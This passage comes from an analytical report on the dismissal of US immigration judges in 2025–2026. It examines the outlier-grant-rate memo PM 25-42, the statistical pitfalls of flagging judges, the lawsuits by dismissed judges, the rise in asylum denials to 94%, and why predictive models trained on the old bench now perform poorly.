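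### What a fair test for outliers would need

PM 25-42 refers to "controlling for sample size and relevant docket characteristics", but it doesn't list the characteristics, name a statistical test or set a threshold. It may not require the controls, since it describes unusual figures as suspicious "particularly" after they are applied. No method for carrying out the policy appears to have been published. EOIR's published performance metrics measure how quickly cases finish and apply to whole courts, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Immigration courts given 'performance metrics'*. None of the memos, lawsuits and news investigations discussed in this section shows the department using a machine-learning model to rate judges or choose whom to dismiss.

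A fair comparison would need at least the following controls.

| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| Court and date | Applicants, binding precedents and policies differ between places and change over time |
| Detention | Detained people have more trouble finding lawyers and evidence |
| Nationality and type of application | Some groups have stronger claims on average |
| Special dockets | One judge may hear most of a court's children's cases |
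| Late filing and criminal convictions | Either can rule out asylum even for someone in danger |
| Cases without a ruling | Counting withdrawn and abandoned claims can greatly change a judge's rate |

Adjusting for whether the applicant had a lawyer is riskier, because the choice to hire one may depend on the judge, and the adjustment could then remove part of the judge's effect.

Researchers have published analyses with many of these controls. Kim and Semet used more than a dozen in their study of removal orders from 2001 to mid-2019. They found that the administration that appointed a judge did not significantly predict whether the judge would order someone removed. The department could publish a similar model and let dismissed judges check how the model treated their cases, though the records would still lack the evidence in each claim.

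Another problem is that the memo compares judges with "EOIR's overall adjudicator corps", whereas most researchers compare judges of the same court. In a national comparison, an ordinary judge in a court with many strong claims could look like an outlier.

A judge's grant rate can be statistically improbable without the judge's decisions being wrong. If 743 judges all applied the same standard to similar cases, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 37 of them by chance. With a large caseload, even a small difference from the average is improbable. If judges on average grant 5.5% of claims, a judge who grants 8% of 2,000 claims has granted asylum to 50 more people than average, which is almost five standard deviations.

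When almost all claims are denied, such a test also finds generous judges far more easily than harsh ones. If the average grant rate is 5.5%, a judge who denies every claim is only 5.5 percentage points below it. A judge with exactly average tendencies would deny 50 claims in a row about 6% of the time, so a test with a 5% threshold would not flag a judge who did so.

### How many judges left

TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 immigration judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or 38% of the 735 employed at the end of fiscal year 2024. Under President Biden, an average of 5% left each year.

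The number of dismissals is smaller and less certain. Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, counted at least 130 between January 2025 and June 2026. Her count, given in *Key Trump Deportation Strategies*, includes 13 supervising judges and nine members of the Board of Immigration Appeals. At least 46 other judges and supervisors accepted the administration's offer to resign early. The Justice Department has disputed such counts. Michigan Public's *The DOJ has been firing judges with immigrant defense backgrounds* reports that when NPR identified 70 dismissed judges by October 2025, a department spokesperson put the number below 55 but could not provide details.

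Some judges who resigned may have done so under pressure. *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (Mathur and Bustillo, 2026) describes dozens of judges who retired or resigned and cited discomfort with new policies on how to decide cases. One, Ana Partida, said she no longer felt free to apply the law as she interpreted it.

The department has since replaced many of them. EOIR (2026) announced that it had hired more than 300 permanent judges in fiscal year 2026 and that the courts had completed nearly 974,000 cases, both records. It had advertised for "deportation judges" and brought in military lawyers as temporary judges. Of the 743 judges whom TRAC found deciding asylum cases that year, only 322 had served before Trump returned to office.

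### The dismissed judges' grant rates

Many of the fired judges had above-average grant rates, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Borderless Magazine's *Immigration Courts Were Never Independent. Why the President Is Testing the Limits* (2026). Satterthwaite reports that 68% of the 78 dismissed judges with public asylum data had granted asylum more often than both the national average and their own court's average.

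That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the judges who stayed were also above both averages. Satterthwaite's figures on judges hired in April and July 2023 provide a better comparison because these judges had the same length of service and the same administration had appointed them. The department dismissed 26 of the 53 hired, and 20 were still on the bench. The table leaves out two dismissed judges without asylum data and assumes that the five remaining judges who were not below both averages were above at least one.

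| Grant rate | Dismissed | Still on the bench | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the national or court average, or both | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| Below both averages | 6 | 15 | 29% |

If dismissals were unrelated to grant rates, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 900 tries. The link is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't show that the department looked at the rates.

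New York shows a similar pattern. On December 1, 2025, the department fired at least seven judges there, according to Schuettler (2025), in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*. They had granted asylum or other relief in 85.5% of cases on average, more than 20 percentage points above the city's average before Trump took office. Individual judges' rates in the city ranged from 3.9% to 96.5%. These figures are not adjusted for the judges' caseloads, and they are somewhat higher than rates for asylum alone because they include other relief.

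The pattern may extend to temporary judges. Mathur and Bustillo report that Christopher Day, an Army Reserve lawyer, granted asylum and other protection more often than his fellow military judges and was then removed. A single case is not enough to establish why he was removed.

### Why the link does not prove a motive

The department could have chosen judges for dismissal based on something else that correlates with high grant rates, most obviously their earlier careers. Of the 26 judges dismissed from the 2023 groups, 16 had experience defending immigrants or providing legal aid, compared with 7 of the 20 who stayed. Former defenders also tend to grant asylum more often. In New York, Schuettler found an average grant rate of 77.8% among judges who had represented immigrants and 60.6% among former immigration prosecutors. So even if the department had selected judges only by their résumés,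 those dismissed would still have had higher grant rates.

Separating the two explanations would require comparing judges with similar careers but different grant rates. Satterthwaite reports that most of the seven former defenders who kept their jobs had either above-average denial rates or experience as prosecutors or at Homeland Security. This suggests that a defense background alone did not always lead to dismissal, but seven judges are too few to settle the question.

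Grant rates can't explain every dismissal, because in February 2025 the department fired a class of 12 new judges who had finished training but had not yet begun to hear cases. PM 25-42 can't have been the basis for many of the other dismissals, because the department had dismissed at least 64 of the judges in Satterthwaite's count by the end of July 2025, three weeks before Owen issued the memo.

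The Justice Department denies targeting judges for their earlier careers. It told NPR that it evaluates all judges on conduct, impartiality, adherence to the law, productivity and professionalism. The department could still use grant rates under these criteria, because PM 25-42 treats unusual outcomes as possible evidence of bias or failure to follow the law. Some supervisors of the dismissed judges disagreed with the department's assessment. Amiena Khan, who supervised 36 judges in New York and was fired along with six of them, told Mathur and Bustillo that every one had been meeting their obligations.

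Supporters of the dismissals argue that the department is correcting a court system that had become too lenient. Matt O'Brien of the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which favors lower immigration, told Bloomberg Government's *Fired Immigration Judges Test Trump's Executive Power in Suits* (2026) that the administration had dismissed judges unwilling or unable to do their jobs correctly. O'Brien had lost his own post as an immigration judge under Biden. Immigration law places the judges under the Attorney General's supervision, and they exercise the Attorney General's authority. Arthur (2026) argues in *White House Declares the 'Era of Amnesty' in the Immigration Courts* that the Attorney General may therefore tell them how to use that authority, within the limits of due process. Arthur, a former immigration judge, says he has no inside knowledge of the dismissals.

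Critics reply that regulations require immigration judges to exercise "independent judgment and discretion", which is difficult if they could be fired for an unpopular ruling. Satterthwaite cites a whistleblower's testimony to Congress that trainers threatened new military judges with removal if they didn't deny asylum in almost all cases. If true, the testimony would be much stronger evidence of motive than any comparison of grant rates, although it concerns temporary judges, not the permanent judges who had already lost their jobs.

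### What the lawsuits could reveal

At least eight dismissed judges had sued by June 2026. Bloomberg Government reports that their claims include discrimination based on sex, ethnicity, age and sexual orientation, as well as retaliation for political ties or past work for immigrants. All eight were Biden appointees whom the department had declined to keep after their two-year probation. They said they had received positive performance reviews.

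Tania Nemer, a judge in Cleveland, was the first fired, in February 2025, while she was hearing cases. The department argued that it could remove her at will and that she had no claim under civil rights law. It also called her complaint "heavy on conclusory statements and speculation", according to Law360's *Nemer v. Bondi et al*. On December 1, 2026, District Judge Sparkle Sooknanan allowed Nemer's discrimination and free speech claims to proceed. She ruled that the president's constitutional powers do not permit the government to break civil rights law or violate the First Amendment when it dismisses immigration judges (Naham, 2026, *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'*). She did not decide whether the department had discriminated against Nemer, but her ruling lets Nemer's lawyers demand documents and testimony that could show how the department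 chose whom to dismiss.

Grant rates could complicate these cases, because in several studies female immigration judges granted asylum more often than their male colleagues. If the department dismissed judges for high grant rates, it would tend to dismiss more women even if nobody considered their sex. A large share of women among those dismissed would not by itself show whether the department chose them for their grant rates or their sex. The government might even defend itself by saying that it acted on the judges' decisions, not their sex.

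A separate dispute concerns judges who had completed probation. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled that immigration judges are "inferior officers" whom the Attorney General can remove at will, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported Justice Department fired 20 immigration judges*. In June 2026, the full Federal Circuit appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to the ruling (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). If the board's view prevails, the Justice Department will be able to dismiss judges without statistical evidence or any stated reason.

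### Why denials rose to 94%

In June 2026, judges denied 94.1% of the asylum claims they ruled on and granted 5.5%, or 771 claims. In the remaining 0.4%, applicants received another kind of relief. TRAC reports that the grant rate had been above 50% earlier in Biden's term and had already fallen to 32% by its end.

Replacing judges can explain part of the later fall, but probably not all of it. Judges who had served before Trump's return made up 43% of those deciding asylum cases in fiscal year 2026. If they had decided 43% of the claims and still granted 32% of those, the overall grant rate would have been about 14% even if the new judges had granted none. This check is rough because the judges who remained were probably already stricter than average.

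TRAC has more direct evidence that denial rates rose among continuing judges. It followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points.

Fear of dismissal is one possible reason for falling grant rates, but the law also changed. In *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court*, Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen report that Eva Saltzman, a Chicago judge fired in July 2026, told them new Board of Immigration Appeals decisions had narrowed eligibility. She said people who would clearly have qualified three years earlier no longer did, so she had decided similar cases differently. Because she was following binding precedent, her grant rate would have fallen even if she had felt no pressure.

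Arthur attributes the change mainly to Biden's policies. He argues that the administration released many people at the border without screening their asylum claims, which left the courts with weaker cases and more people who never appeared. It also dismissed, terminated or closed nearly a million cases. Many of these probably involved weak claims, so removing them made the grant rate look higher.

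But missed hearings can't explain most of the fall. If abandoned claims count as denials, the grant rate in Arthur's own figures fell from 36.2% in fiscal year 2024 to 7.0% in the last three months of 2025. Weaker claims may have contributed more, but the hearing records can't show how much. A change in the national caseload also wouldn't explain why, among judges hired in the same months, those with higher grant rates were more likely to be dismissed.

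### Why the published grant rates differ

News outlets, researchers and the White House have published national grant rates ranging from 2% to 13% for this period. Their figures differ mostly because they cover different months and count different cases as decisions.

| Grant rate | Period | Divided by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2% | October–December 2025 | Grants and denials | Arthur |
| 7.0% | October–December 2025 | Grants, denials and abandoned claims | Arthur |
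| 5.5% | June 2026 | Rulings on the merits | TRAC |
| 2.1% | January–August 2026 | Apparently all outcomes | Fitzpatrick and colleagues |

The first two rates are based on the same 3,250 grants. Judges also issued 21,309 denials in those months, and another 22,106 applications were abandoned. The White House announced a rate of 7% in April 2026 without showing its calculation, and Arthur suggests that it counted abandoned claims.

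Matthew Beese, a Chicago judge whom the department appointed in October 2025, had granted 13 of 802 claims, denied 212 and ruled 511 abandoned. His grant rate is 5.8% of the claims he granted or denied, but 1.6% of all 802. Fitzpatrick and colleagues use all claims to calculate the rate for Chicago's new judges, who together granted 25 of 1,638, or 1.5%. Comparing that figure with a longer-serving judge's rate on TRAC's list would greatly exaggerate how much the judges differ.

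### How a judge becomes an outlier without changing

A test that compares judges with their colleagues has a further weakness when the department applying it also chooses those colleagues. In a hypothetical example, a court has five judges who hear similar cases and grant 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of claims. Each year, the department dismisses anyone whose grant rate is more than 1.5 times the court's average and hires a replacement who grants 10%.

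| Year | Judges' grant rates | Average | Dismissed if above | Judge dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 30% | 45% | The one who grants 50% |
| 2 | 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 22% | 33% | The one who grants 40% |
| 3 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% | 16% | 24% | The one who grants 30% |
| 4 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20% | 12% | 18% | The one who grants 20% |

The judge who grants 20% of claims is stricter than average in the first year and too generous to keep the job by the fourth, although neither the judge nor the cases have changed. Controlling for docket characteristics wouldn't help, because all five judges receive the same mix of claims. A larger sample would only make the judge's rate look more improbable.

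If the rule had also applied to judges more than 50% below the average, the judge who grants 10% of claims would have been an outlier in the first year. By the third year, that rate would have been within the permitted range because most judges on the court had the same rate.

The date range can mislead in a similar way. TRAC's latest reports combine decisions from fiscal year 2021 through June 2026, so they list judges who left in early 2025 beside judges hired in 2026. These two groups cannot be compared fairly because they decided no cases in the same months.

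### Old models and a new bench

A model trained on the old bench's decisions would now predict badly. Always predicting denial is now about 94% accurate for claims that judges rule on. On older cases, the full model of Dunn and colleagues was 82% accurate, compared with 65% for always guessing the same outcome. If the model were still 82% accurate today, it would be about 12 percentage points less accurate than always predicting denial.

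It would probably not even keep that accuracy. In another invented example, Judges A and B each decide 100 claims in each period, and an old model has learned to predict grants for A and denials for B.

| | When the model was trained | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A's grant rate | 60% | 10% |
| Judge B's grant rate | 20% | 2% |
| Accuracy of always predicting denial | 60% | 94% |
| Accuracy of the old model | 70% | 54% |
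| AUC of the old model | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The model still predicts that all of Judge A's applicants will win, so it is wrong about 90 of them. But its AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases, hardly falls, because A is still the more generous judge. The old model might still help show which of two judges who remain on the bench is more favorable, but its estimates of an applicant's chances would be far too high.

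Predicting denial in every case is now right 94% of the time, even though an applicant is five times as likely to win before Judge A as before Judge B. In the earlier period, an applicant was three times as likely to win before Judge A.

A model trained on data from before Trump's return would have no decisions by the 421 of 743 judges who joined later, unless some had served before. Even TRAC left 217 judges out of its 2026 reports because they had decided too few asylum cases. A model could use a new judge's earlier career instead, but the relationship between careers and decisions may have changed along with the law and the risk of dismissal.

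Retraining on recent cases would help, but slowly. There were 771 grants in June 2026, about one for each judge who decided asylum cases that year. If a new judge's true grant rate is 5%, the rate observed over the first 100 decisions will usually fall between 1% and 9%. A model would need several hundred decisions from each judge to reliably distinguish one who grants 3% of claims from one who grants 8%.
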